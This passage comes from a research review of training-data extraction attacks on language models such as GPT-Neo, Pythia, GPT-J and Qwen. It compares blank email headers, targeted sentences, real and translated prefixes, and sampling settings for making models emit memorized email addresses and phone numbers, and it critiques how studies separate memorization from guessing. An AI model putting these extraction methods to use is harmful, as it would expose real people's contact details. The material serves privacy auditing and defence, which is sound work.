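In the Enron results, one version of the attack used the original GPT-Neo as its substitute model, and GPT-Neo's training data already included the Enron emails. Some of its prompts may therefore have worked because the substitute had been trained on the same emails the attack was meant to recover. Another version chose its prompts with a model fine-tuned on the mailing list instead, and it found almost as many addresses from the fine-tuned GPT-Neo (2,471). But the model that chose those prompts had also started out as GPT-Neo, so it too had been trained on the Enron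 emails.

The attack found 534 addresses from GPT-Neo that two earlier methods both missed. Keum and colleagues take this as evidence that their prompts reach different parts of the training data, and recommend that auditors use several methods together. But two random searches will usually find partly different sets even when they use the same method, because many addresses have only a modest chance of appearing in either. The two versions of the new attack shared 1,884 addresses, and each found about 600 that the other missed. Together, the new attack and the two earlier methods found 3,250 different addresses in 600,000 outputs. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from using different methods and how much from tripling the number of outputs.

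Keum and colleagues measured the effect of more outputs by continuing one search from 200,000 outputs to a million. The number of distinct addresses rose from 2,513 to about 4,000. The search found a new address about once every 80 outputs during the first 200,000, and about once every 540 over the next 800,000. The two earlier methods slowed in the same way.

As the prompts grew from one token to three, the number of different Enron addresses fell from 2,471 to 2,310, while the count for the mailing list showed no clear trend. Keum and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt confines the model to a narrower range of contexts, which helps an attacker who wants a particular person's address but not an attacker who wants as many different addresses as possible.

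The best temperature also depended on the type of identifier. The yield of email addresses was steady between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, while the yield of personal names was highest at 1.4. Most names are shorter than the email addresses in this data, which average about ten tokens, and can still be extracted when sampling is more random.

Repetition in the training data had a much larger effect than the choice of attack. Emails often repeat the same text because people quote earlier messages in their replies. When Keum and colleagues removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more from the Enron emails and fine-tuned GPT-Neo again, the same version of the attack found 50 different addresses instead of 2,513. The new model was also much worse at predicting emails, so the fall may partly reflect the loss of useful text. On the mailing list, which contained less repetition, the number fell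 only from 740 to 609.

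## Seven models and the Enron emails: invented and real identifiers

The models that leaked addresses from web prompts had all just been fine-tuned on those addresses. Makhlouf and colleagues ran a similar open-ended search on seven models as released, trained only on the Pile. They counted the identifiers that occurred in the Enron emails and the far larger number that did not.

### Sixty-three runs

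Four of the models are Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The other three are two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In each run, the researchers sent one model 5,000 prompts of one style. They ran every combination of model and style with three random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws, for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs. All runs used top-k sampling with *k* = 40, temperature 1 and a limit of 256 generated tokens per output.

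They used three styles of prompt:

- A blank header is one of four email headers with lines such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" and no names or addresses filled in.
- A targeted sentence is one of 813 phrases that lead up to an identifier, such as "please send an email to".
- A real opening is the first twelve words of a training email that contains at least one identifier.

The blank-header runs repeat the same four prompts about 1,250 times each, so they depend entirely on sampling.

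To verify the results, Makhlouf and colleagues listed every identifier that occurs in both the original Enron emails and the processed copy in the Pile, because processing had removed some identifiers. The list has 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers. They count each identifier once, ignoring capitalization in addresses and comparing only the ten digits of phone numbers.

### How many of the addresses were real

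With targeted sentences, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo wrote an average of 1,632 different strings per run that looked like email addresses. Only 27 of them, about one in 60, were on the list. The proportion was about the same for phone numbers, at 15 out of 939.

The sentences came from *The Good and The Bad* by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who had tried them on the same model, also with 5,000 prompts.

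| | Reported by Zeng and colleagues | Distinct strings in the right format, Makhlouf and colleagues | Verified, Makhlouf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 245 | 1,632 | 27 |
| Phone numbers | 27 | 939 | 15 |

Zeng and colleagues present the 245 addresses as extracted from the training data, but they don't describe checking them against it. If they counted any string in the right format, most of the addresses may be invented. If all 245 are real, the model leaked nine times as many addresses as it did in the later test. The two studies used different decoding settings, so we can't tell from comparing them which possibility is closer to the truth.

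The uncertainty matters because Zeng and colleagues used this count to test a defence against leaks of training data, in which software looks up relevant documents and puts them in front of the prompt, as many chatbots do. With the documents added, the count of addresses from the model's training fell from 245 to between 2 and 4. But the added text may lead the model to write fewer addresses of any kind, real or invented.

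The researchers' own control experiment also suggests that most of the 245 addresses were not memorized. Random characters in front of the prompt cut the count from 245 to 62. In a separate test, the researchers submitted the first 100 tokens of 1,000 training emails and compared each output with the original text. Random characters made almost no difference there, with 211 close matches instead of 213. The difference between the two tests could also be because a short prompt is easier to disrupt than a 100-token one. The looked-up documents reduced the close matches to between 33 and 70, which is better evidence for the defence than the address count.

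### Where the check can go wrong

An address missing from the Enron list may still be real, because Makhlouf and colleagues checked only one of the Pile's 22 collections of text. A sentence about contacting a support desk resembles a web page more than an office email, so the model may well have completed it with a real address from a company's website. The count of 27 is therefore a minimum, and the true share of real addresses could be well above one in 60.

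Makhlouf and colleagues say they chose Enron because no other public collection is both in a known training set and rich in real personal information. But Ruzzetti and colleagues had already gathered 4,503 phone numbers from the web pages in the Pile, so a broader check seems possible.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may have guessed a verified address rather than memorized it. Huang and colleagues left Enron's own addresses out of their test for this reason. Makhlouf and colleagues count such addresses on the grounds that a real person's contact details are exposed either way. That is reasonable for measuring exposure, but the verified count can't be used as a count of memorized addresses.

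Phone numbers are guessable in this kind of test too. Any of 27,262 numbers counts here, whereas in the GPT-J experiments with one target per prompt, the model had to produce one particular person's number. Suppose that a company owns all 10,000 numbers that begin with the same six digits, and that 2,000 of them occur in its emails. A model that has learned only those six digits and makes up the other four will produce a verified number once in every five attempts on average.

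All seven models were trained on data that included the Enron emails. Testing a model trained without them would have shown how many matches arise by chance.

### A blank header against real opening words

The table gives the average number of verified identifiers per run.

| Model | Emails, blank header | Emails, targeted sentence | Emails, real opening | Phones, blank header | Phones, targeted sentence | Phones, real opening |
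|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 7 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 88 | 3 | 75 | 45 | 7 | 35 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 172 | 27 | 163 | 58 | 15 | 58 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 263 | 18 | 184 | 90 | 22 | 74 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 374 | 114 | 413 | 76 | 59 | 180 |

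GPT-J produced 374 real email addresses per run after a blank header and 413 after the opening words of real emails. The difference is too small to mean much, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals given by Makhlouf and colleagues, ± 75 and ± 44, overlap. Each interval extends about two and a half standard deviations either way because three runs are very few for estimating random variation. Both Pythia models above 400 million parameters did better with a blank header, the smaller one slightly and the larger one clearly, with an average of 263 addresses against 184.

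A flaw in the search may also have raised the counts for real openings slightly. When an output did not begin with an exact copy of the prompt, the program searched the whole text, including the words the researchers had supplied. This happened in 1.0 and 1.4 per cent of the outputs in two runs that they repeated.

GPT-J produced 76 ± 17 phone numbers per run after a blank header and 180 ± 23 after real openings. These intervals are far apart, so the difference is not due to random sampling. None of the other six models shows a comparable gain, and several produced fewer phone numbers after real openings. Perhaps only GPT-J had memorized enough whole emails to get from the opening to the signature, where phone numbers usually are. A blank header, by contrast, prompts the model to fill in names and addresses straight away.

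Targeted sentences found the fewest email addresses with every model, although they are direct requests for an address. Makhlouf and colleagues think a blank header probably works because it looks like the beginning of an Enron email. Huang and colleagues' header prompts had also succeeded where a bare name failed.

Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs only the ability to send queries. This is nearly right for email addresses, but an attacker who prompts with an email header also assumes that the training data contains emails, and still has to pick out the real addresses. Given a blank header, GPT-J generated 4,963 different addresses per run, and only one in 13 was on the Enron list.

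### A count per run and a rate per person

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that true prefixes help GPT-J a great deal. Those prefixes ended just before the identifier, whereas a real opening here comes from the top of the email and may be hundreds of tokens away from the identifier.

Gao and colleagues give the average length of an Enron email in the Pile as 1.78 kibibytes, or a little over 500 tokens at the Pile's overall rate of 0.29 tokens per byte. The twelve words of the opening take up perhaps 20 tokens, and the model then generates at most 256 more, so it would stop about halfway through an email of average length. Many emails are shorter, but the model would still have to reproduce everything between the opening and the identifier, or at least return to the memorized text before the identifier.

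The scoring also differs. If the opening of one of Marta Ellingsby's emails leads the model to write Varrowe's and Lundry's real addresses for the first time in a run, the verified count rises by two, but a test that targets Ellingsby would record a failure.

Two similar counts for GPT-J measure different things. With 100-token prefixes, Ruzzetti and colleagues recovered the addresses of 476 of the 3,333 people they targeted (14.3 per cent), counting an address only if it followed from its owner's prefix. With real openings, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 413 addresses per run, counting any address on a list of 86,689 (0.5 per cent of the list). Dividing 413 by the 5,000 prompts gives about 8 per cent, but that is not a success rate either, because one output can contain several addresses and repeats do not count.

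For collecting real email addresses, regardless of whose they are, a short piece of genuine text works about as well as a blank header. Keum and colleagues had found something similar in fine-tuned models, where very short prompts produced the widest range of Enron addresses. The comparison with a blank header is therefore little evidence of how useful a true prefix is to someone who wants a particular person's address.

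### Model size

The four Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so comparing them shows the effect of size. With blank headers, the average number of verified addresses was 1, 6, 88 and 263, from the smallest model to the largest. Makhlouf and colleagues note that the largest model has about nine times as many parameters as the 160-million-parameter one and leaked about 40 times as many addresses.

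That ratio is very uncertain, because the smaller count is 6 ± 5. The count also grew unevenly with model size. It rose about fifteenfold from 160 million to 410 million parameters, a 2.5-fold increase in size, and then tripled from 410 million to 1.4 billion, a 3.4-fold increase. The second step is close to what Hayes and colleagues found with larger Pythia models, where doubling the parameters roughly doubled the sampled extraction rate. The steep first step may reflect a minimum size below which a model retains hardly any addresses, and it would be unwise to extrapolate from it to larger models.

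Larger models wrote more addresses, and a larger share of them were real. After blank headers, the smallest Pythia model wrote 379 different addresses per run, of which one was on the list. The largest wrote 6,382, of which 4.1 per cent were on it. GPT-J wrote fewer, but 7.5 per cent of them were real. Counting invented addresses together with real ones therefore obscures some of the effect of size. GPT-J would look safer than the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model if judged by the number of address-like strings, but it exposed more people.

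The differences between model families were less consistent. The two models with between 100 and 200 million parameters, one from each family, gave nearly identical results. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model yielded more identifiers than the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo in five of six comparisons, but the two also differ in training settings and slightly in size.

### How often an identifier occurred in the training data

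Makhlouf and colleagues also counted how often each identifier on their list occurs in the Pile. They then pooled all 63 runs and calculated the share of each group that appeared in at least one output.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses on the list | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
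| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |
| All | 86,689 | 1,843 | 2.1% |

An address that occurred 50 times or more was about 160 times as likely to be recovered as one that occurred once. The most repeated 5 per cent of addresses made up nearly two thirds of those recovered. Few addresses occur only once, partly because the Pile includes the Enron emails twice, and partly because signatures recur in every message and every reply that quotes it.

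The results for phone numbers followed a similar curve but started higher. The models recovered 1.4 per cent of the numbers that occurred once, 1.6 per cent of those that occurred two or three times, and 1.5 per cent of those that occurred four or five times. The share then rose to 3.0 per cent for 6 to 13 occurrences, 6.4 per cent for 14 to 45, and 26.3 per cent for more than 45. In all, the models recovered 1,091 phone numbers, or 4.0 per cent of the list.

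Both curves start flat, as they would if the models were guessing. Memorized identifiers should appear more often if they have five occurrences than if they have one, whereas a made-up number is as likely to match a real one in either case. Guessing within a company's block of numbers could also explain why rare phone numbers appeared more often than rare email addresses, even though phone numbers were much harder to extract in the tests with one target per prompt. If so, many of the identifiers found in the top rows may not be memorized, and the contrast between rare and common identifiers would be even sharper than the table suggests.

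These shares come from the combined 315,000 outputs of seven models. No single run came close to recovering a quarter of the common addresses. GPT-J's best average was 413 addresses, which would be only 9 per cent of the common ones even if all 413 were common.

Common addresses may also differ from rare ones in other ways, for instance by being shorter or following Enron's standard pattern more often. To separate the effect of repetition from such differences, an experimenter has to randomly assign how often each text occurs. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used a template to write short biographies of invented people, each with nine details including an email address, and inserted them into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

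More copies of a biography led to more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer copies. Given most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing details with close to 100 per cent accuracy after only 16 copies. In some of these tests the model chose from a list of candidates, which is easier than writing an address unaided.

Sixteen copies had far less effect on the Enron addresses. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered only 2.5 per cent of those that occurred 14 to 49 times. This is partly because most of the Enron models are much smaller, and partly because the tests differed. Wei and colleagues asked about each person in turn and supplied the text around the missing detail, while Makhlouf and colleagues ran an open-ended search and checked which addresses appeared. An address that doesn't appear in such a search may still be easy to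 extract with the right prefix.

Besides the number of copies, the amount of training data and the timing of the copies affect memorization. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies led to weaker memorization on nearly all their tests when the training data grew from 100 to 500 billion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter had memorized more than one that saw them throughout. The threshold of fifty occurrences in the Pile therefore can't be assumed to hold for other models.

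Makhlouf and colleagues advise developers to count how often each email address and phone number occurs before training and to mask the ones that recur. Removing duplicate documents would not be enough, since the same signature can appear in many different messages. Masking every address and number that occurred 14 or more times would have covered 83 per cent of the email addresses that the seven models revealed, but only 59 per cent of the phone numbers.

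## Pythia: remembered identifiers and guessable ones

Some of the Enron addresses and phone numbers that Makhlouf and colleagues verified may have been guesses. Tests that pair each prefix with a single target make lucky matches less likely, but a correct completion still doesn't prove that the model memorized that record. The prefix may contain the person's name and employer, which together can make up most of an email address. Or the identifier may be so common that the model writes it in many contexts.

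### 483 identifiers checked by hand

Automatic searches for identifiers return many false matches, since plenty of ten-digit strings are not phone numbers. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, therefore checked their test set by hand. Of 1,000 matches their search rules found in the Pile, 483 were real: 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses and 142 North American phone numbers. Only 28 per cent of the apparent phone numbers were real.

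Six Pythia models each received up to 80 tokens of the true prefix for each identifier and generated a continuation with greedy decoding. The table shows how many identifiers each model reproduced exactly.

| Parameters | Email addresses, of 214 | IP addresses, of 127 | Phone numbers, of 142 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2.7% |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 | 8.3% |
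| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 3 | 11.0% |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 | 12.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 | 13.6% |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, but only up to 2.8 billion parameters. The counts for phone numbers are too small to show a trend.

The 6.9-billion-parameter model often got part of an identifier right. It produced the correct domain for 66 email addresses and the correct part before the @ sign for 56, but both for only 42. For the 61 phone numbers written without the country code, it got 12 area codes right but only 2 complete numbers. A town in the prefix could be enough to suggest an area code, and a company name could be enough to suggest a domain.

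Subramani and colleagues measure the effect of prefix length with an average similarity score, not a leak rate. To score an output, they divide the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the target by the target's length, then subtract the result from one. The average score rose as the prefix grew from 10 to 80 tokens. For the largest model it was already 0.34 at 10 tokens, but this does not mean that a third of the identifiers leaked, because wrong outputs can also score above zero. If the target is mellingsby@northquay.example and the model writes t.varrowe@northquay.example, the score is 0.64, although the address belongs to someone else.

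The study counts every exact match as memorization, but it does not test whether the model would have written the same support address, or an IP address from a software manual, after any other technical text.

### A second query with the wrong prefix

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, added a check of this kind. Maricato tested 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. For each document, Maricato gave Pythia the text just before the identifier and sampled 32 continuations at temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p limit, then repeated the query with a mismatched prefix from an unrelated context. A document counts as leaking only if Pythia generated the identifier after the original prefix and not after the mismatched one.

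| | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses reproduced, before the control | 68 of 300 (22.7%) | 80 of 300 (26.7%) |
| Email addresses reproduced, after the control | 51 of 300 (17.0%) | 64 of 300 (21.3%) |
| Phone numbers reproduced, after the control | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | 19 of 200 (9.5%) |
| All documents, after the control | 64 of 500 (12.8%) | 83 of 500 (16.6%) |

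The control removed a fifth of the email addresses that the larger model had reproduced. Without it, those addresses would have counted as leaks from particular documents, even though the model also wrote them in the wrong place.

With the control applied, the leak rate rose steadily with model size, from 5.6 per cent at 410 million parameters to 16.6 per cent at 6.9 billion. Given mismatched prefixes, models of every size produced the identifiers of about 6 per cent of the documents, so the larger models were not simply writing common identifiers more often.

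The control can still miss a common identifier. If an address has a 3 per cent chance of appearing in any one continuation of unrelated text, there is about a 38 per cent chance that it will appear in none of the 32 draws and be wrongly counted as specific to its document.

In the same paper, Maricato reports a largely negative result on membership inference. Maricato compared documents from the Pile's training set with documents from its test set, which Pythia was not trained on. A simple classifier that used only the words in each document separated the two groups a little better than chance, and adding statistics from the model's samples did not significantly improve it. Maricato argues that this is because averaging over all documents hides the few that the model reproduces word for word, and that privacy audits should therefore report extraction document by document.

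### Code, prose and deduplicated training data

Of the 500 prefixes, 95 were code, markup or configuration files. The 6.9-billion-parameter model leaked the identifier after 35.8 per cent of these and after 12.1 per cent of the 405 prose prefixes. Code made up a fifth of the sample but two fifths of the leaks. Programmers copy files between projects, often with the author's name and address at the top, so an address in a code file may occur many more times than one in an ordinary web page. The leak rate for prose tripled from 4.0 per cent in the smallest model to 12.1 per cent in the largest.

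If copying causes the leakage, removing duplicates from the training data should reduce it. Maricato tested this with two versions of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, one trained on the ordinary Pile and one on a deduplicated copy. After the control, the deduplicated model leaked slightly more, at 14.0 per cent against 12.8. Before the control, both models reproduced the same 77 identifiers, and the ordinary model reproduced another 9 and the deduplicated model another 13. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

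*Leak It* cautions that the test could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points. As a rough range, the counts before the control are consistent with anything from a reduction of about one point to an increase of about two and a half. The comparison is also flawed. Deduplication shrank the Pile from about 300 billion to 207 billion tokens, but the developers trained both models on about 300 billion, so the deduplicated model went through its data about one and a half times. This repetition may have cancelled some of the benefit of deduplication.

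The kind of deduplication probably matters too. The developers removed only near-duplicate documents, so signatures and licence notices repeated across different documents remained. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* that most of the passages deduplicated Pythia models could reproduce from their first 32 tokens had at least six duplicates. When Keum and colleagues removed repeated passages instead of whole documents, their attack found only a small fraction as many Enron addresses. Maricato's result is therefore evidence against relying on document-level deduplication, but not against deduplication in general.

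### Why a longer prefix also helps with unseen text

Maricato also varied the temperature, top-p and prefix length, but mainly to measure recovery of ordinary text, and only with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The target was the next 64 tokens of a document, and the score was the share of the target's 5-grams (overlapping five-item sequences) that appeared in the samples. *Leak It* reports the difference between the average scores for training documents and unseen ones.

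Temperature and top-p had little effect on the gap, which stayed between 0.122 and 0.135 for temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 and top-p from 0.9 to 1. A smaller test on email addresses, at only two temperatures, gave a similar result.

Longer prefixes needed fewer samples. With a 16-token prefix, about 8 samples gave 90 per cent of the gap that 32 samples gave. With 64 tokens, one sample was enough. A longer prefix concentrates the model's probability on fewer continuations, so further samples mostly repeat the first.

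With 50-token prefixes, GPT-J exposed about twice as many people's email addresses in 64 draws as in one greedy attempt, so one attempt may not be enough for an attacker. The sweeps gave a different result partly because of their scoring, in which a partly correct 64-token passage still earns points, while an identifier has to be right in full. The sweep results also mostly reflect code. The gap was 0.44 for documents from GitHub, a code-sharing site, but at most 0.014 for Wikipedia, general web pages and scientific papers.

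The gap in recovery between training documents and documents the model had never seen was already 0.13 with a 16-token prefix. It peaked at around 32 tokens and then narrowed, because recovery kept rising for training documents but rose faster for unseen ones.

Longer prefixes help a model complete unseen text because documents contain repetition. A program reuses variable names, and a news story mentions the same people several times. Prashanth and colleagues point out that a model can continue a numbered list or a repeated phrase exactly even if that text was never in its training data.

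The same thing can happen with identifiers. After "Email:" alone, a model that was not trained on Marta Ellingsby's signature has no basis for predicting her address. After a prefix that also contains her name and "Northquay Timber", only a handful of addresses are plausible. A longer prefix may include a colleague's address, which reveals the company's domain and naming pattern. When the extraction rate for email addresses rises with prefix length, as it did for GPT-J, some of the increase may come from better guessing.

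### Clues that spell out the answer

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such clues explain most of the leaks in this literature. They measure the clues in a prefix by finding the longest run of characters it shares with the identifier, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and dividing the run's length by the identifier's. For email addresses, they calculate this separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, leaving out endings such as ".com", and average the two results, weighted by the length of each part.

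In Marta Ellingsby's signature, the prefix contains 9 of the 10 letters of "mellingsby" (as "ellingsby") and all 9 letters of "northquay", so the overlap is 18/19, or about 0.95.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. The largest model has 13 billion parameters. They took about 49,000 web pages in 32 languages, each with a name, an email address and a phone number. They gave the models the 100 tokens before each identifier and used greedy decoding.

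The largest model completed 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent). The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or another extension that differed by only one or two digits. Half of the 118 were on French pages, which contained many such near-duplicates. When the researchers counted only prefixes with an overlap below 0.5, both success rates fell almost to zero.

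They also repeated the test on 16,826 records from outside the training data, after removing any email address that occurred in the training set. At each level of overlap, the models completed about as many identifiers from these records as from the training records. This is the strongest part of the case, because the models cannot have memorized addresses that were not in their training data.

Prompts that contained only a name, or a name and the person's other identifier, were even less successful. The largest model's success rate was 0.06 per cent for email addresses. More than 80 per cent of the addresses it got right were Gmail addresses, most of them close to the person's name. Luo and colleagues conclude that clues explain reported leaks better than memorization does, and that researchers should test for memorization only where the clues are weak.

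The comparison with unseen records supports this conclusion for the models they tested, but it is less clear that the conclusion holds for GPT-J and Pythia. Luo and colleagues repeated the overlap measurement with GPT-J on the Enron emails, where the averages were closer together, at 0.77 for the 333 addresses the model got right and 0.55 for the rest. They report no comparison with unseen records for GPT-J. In the GPT-Neo test by Huang and colleagues, the success rate was several times lower for people outside the training data, so training on the emails did matter there.

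A high overlap also doesn't prove that the model guessed. The wrong address marta.ellingsby@northquay.example has an overlap of 1, higher than the true address. A clue narrows the choice to a few likely addresses, and a model that regularly picks the right one may have memorized it. Excluding prefixes with strong clues removes these cases along with the guesses. Because many people's addresses contain their names, the rule excludes a large share of email addresses.

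A few correct answers are hard to explain by clues. The largest model completed one address on a Belarusian page with no overlap, and a phone number on an English page with an overlap of only 0.20. Either it had memorized these identifiers, or they appeared so often in its training data that it would produce them whatever the prompt.

### What each control leaves in

The mismatched-prefix control does not answer this objection, because replacing the whole prefix also removes the name and the employer. A model that guessed Ellingsby's address from her name will fail to write it after the mismatched text, and the control will then count the address as a leak from her document. Luo and colleagues' unseen records show that a model can reproduce an identifier from a document outside its training data when the clues are strong, contrary to Maricato's argument that it cannot do so by chance.

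| Why the model wrote the identifier | Does it pass the mismatched-prefix control? | Does it pass a limit on clues? |
|---|---|---|
| It memorized the record, and the prefix contains few clues | yes | yes |
| It memorized the record, and the prefix contains strong clues | yes | no |
| It guessed from strong clues | yes | no |
| It writes this identifier in many contexts | usually not | yes, if the prefix contains few clues |

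The 21.3 per cent for email addresses in *Leak It* therefore includes an unknown number of correct guesses. The 9.5 per cent for phone numbers is better evidence of memorization, because a person's name does not reveal their phone number. But repeated sampling can also produce a correct phone number by chance. If the prefix contains a fax number that differs from the target only in its last two digits, a model that copies the other digits and picks those two at random has about a 28 per cent chance of producing the target in 32 draws.

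Neither control separates a memorized address from a guessed one when the clues are strong. The direct way to tell them apart is to train a second model without the record and see how well it predicts the address. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to define memorization. A model has memorized a string once its loss on the string falls below the lowest loss that a model trained without the string ever reaches. The memorization score is the gap between these two losses divided by that lowest loss.

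Suppose a model trained without Ellingsby's signature gives her address a probability of 0.05 at best, and a model trained with it gives 0.30. Using natural logarithms, the losses are 3.00 and 1.20, so the score is (3.00 − 1.20)/3.00, or 0.6. If both models gave the address a probability of 0.30, the score would be zero, no matter how often an attacker obtained the address.

Retraining a large model for every record takes too much compute. Ghosh and colleagues avoid retraining by using unseen strings of the same frequency as stand-ins. This works well in their main experiments, which use artificial languages whose grammar they know. It is harder to find an unseen person whose address is exactly as predictable as Ellingsby's.

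An easier check is to calculate how often a guesser would succeed. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) does this for phone numbers that appeared in conversations with GPT-J and two Pythia models. Its hypothetical guesser takes the first six digits from the model's output and picks the last four at random. For Pythia 6.9B, 6.8 per cent of these guesses would be on the study's reference list of real numbers, compared with 39.0 per cent of the numbers the model wrote. For GPT-J, the figures were 4.1 and 20.8 per cent. Random guessing within a block of numbers would therefore explain only about a sixth of the matches for Pythia 6.9B and a fifth for GPT-J, although a guesser who knew which numbers in a block were in use would do better.

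The same study built four possible Enron email addresses from each pair of capitalized words in a conversation, such as a first name and a surname. Between 2.5 and 3.8 per cent of these addresses were real. Usually no more than one of the four forms can be right, so up to about 15 per cent of the pairs may have led to a real address.

### Translated and reworded prefixes

Rewording a prefix but keeping its names is another way to test whether a model remembers an identifier or guesses it from clues. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) did this as part of a study of translation, *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They took English web pages from the Pile with 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers, as well as a set of Twitter handles. They translated the 200 tokens before each identifier into French, Italian, Spanish and German.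 They also had language models paraphrase the prefixes, with instructions to copy names, dates and web addresses exactly.

The table shows how many identifiers two of the seven models completed with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5 7B is a multilingual model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Prefix | GPT-J, email addresses | GPT-J, phone numbers | Qwen2.5 7B, email addresses | Qwen2.5 7B, phone numbers |
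|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 726 | 495 | 328 | 285 |
| French translation | 121 | 18 | 210 | 54 |
| Spanish translation | 108 | 21 | 227 | 61 |
| English paraphrase | 226 | 50 | 123 | 31 |
| French paraphrase | 71 | 22 | 51 | 23 |

When given English paraphrases instead of the originals, GPT-J completed fewer than a third as many email addresses and a tenth as many phone numbers. If it had relied only on names and other clues, the paraphrases should have worked about as well. Much of its success with the originals therefore seems to depend on their exact wording, as one would expect if it had memorized the pages. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrases also changed the order of names, and some may no longer have ended with words that lead straight into an address.

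Translated prefixes recovered some identifiers from every model. The researchers searched the web for 600 of the translations and found no exact copies, so the models had probably not seen that text. Faithful translations generally worked better than English paraphrases for the two multilingual families, Qwen and Meta's Llama, but they worked worse for GPT-J, whose training text was mostly English.

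Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models store memorized content in a form that several languages can reach. They support this with the finding that the internal representations of a passage and its translation were most alike in the middle layers of the network. The extraction results alone cannot establish the conclusion. A translation keeps the names of people and companies and the web addresses, so the model can still guess identifiers from them. GPT-J's results fit that explanation, since it kept about 15 per cent of its email addresses after translation but only about 3 per cent of its phone numbers. Qwen kept about a fifth of its phone numbers, which it could not have guessed from names. But its developers have not disclosed its training data, and it may have seen the same numbers on a company's French or Spanish pages.

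The paper also doesn't mention excluding pages where the identifier already appears in the prefix and the model only has to copy it. Such copying might explain why GPT-J, given the original prefixes, completed 16.5 per cent of the phone numbers and 15.5 per cent of the email addresses, whereas most other studies found phone numbers much harder to extract. The paper ranks phone numbers as the least likely to leak, but it compares counts from sets of different sizes.

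Even with these doubts, the results matter for testing and protecting models. A filter that blocks prompts copied from the training data would let a translation through, and an audit that uses only English prompts could miss leaks in other languages. An attacker can use a faithful translation of the surrounding text in place of the original, especially with a multilingual model, but a rough account of the page recovers far less.

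## Models trained on known private records: how much the attacker must know

Paraphrased prefixes give only a rough estimate of how many identifiers a model memorized and how many it guessed from clues. Researchers who add the private records to the training data themselves can estimate this more accurately, because they can measure the guessing rate on the same model before that training. They can also choose how much the attacker knows. The attacker may know nothing about any particular person, as when Borkar and colleagues planted email addresses, or may have a name, a redacted record or even most of the secret value.

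### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on human rights judgments, Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They distinguished three attacks by how much the attacker knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the records and collects whatever identifiers the model writes. In reconstruction, the attacker has a passage with the identifier blacked out and tries to recover it. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the correct identifier. Most of their results concern people's names, and they left out names that the original GPT-2 could already produce.

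The extraction test used 15,000 outputs generated from an empty prompt. The 774-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the judgments produced 23 per cent of the names in its training data, and 30 per cent of the names it generated were real.

An earlier reconstruction attack used greedy decoding to continue the text before the gap, and recovered 5.8 per cent of the names from this model. Lukas and colleagues instead sampled 64 continuations and put each name that appeared in them into the gap. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to the whole passage, including the words after the gap. The most probable version contained the right name in 18.3 per cent of cases. GPT-2 generates text from left to right, so it can't use the later words when it generates a name, but those words affect the probability of the completed passage.

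On the Enron emails, this scoring identified the right name about 70 per cent of the time when the samples contained it. Most failures therefore occurred because the samples did not include the name. Inference avoids this problem by giving the attacker a list of candidates that includes the right one. For a gap in a judgment, the attacker chose correctly 70 per cent of the time from 100 candidates, compared with about 1 per cent for random choice, and 51 per cent of the time from 500 candidates, compared with about 0.2 per cent.

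### Scrubbing and differential privacy

Lukas and colleagues tested two defences. One of them, scrubbing, removes identifiers from the text before training. An automatic tagger marks names, places, dates and similar strings, and a program replaces each one with a blank marker.

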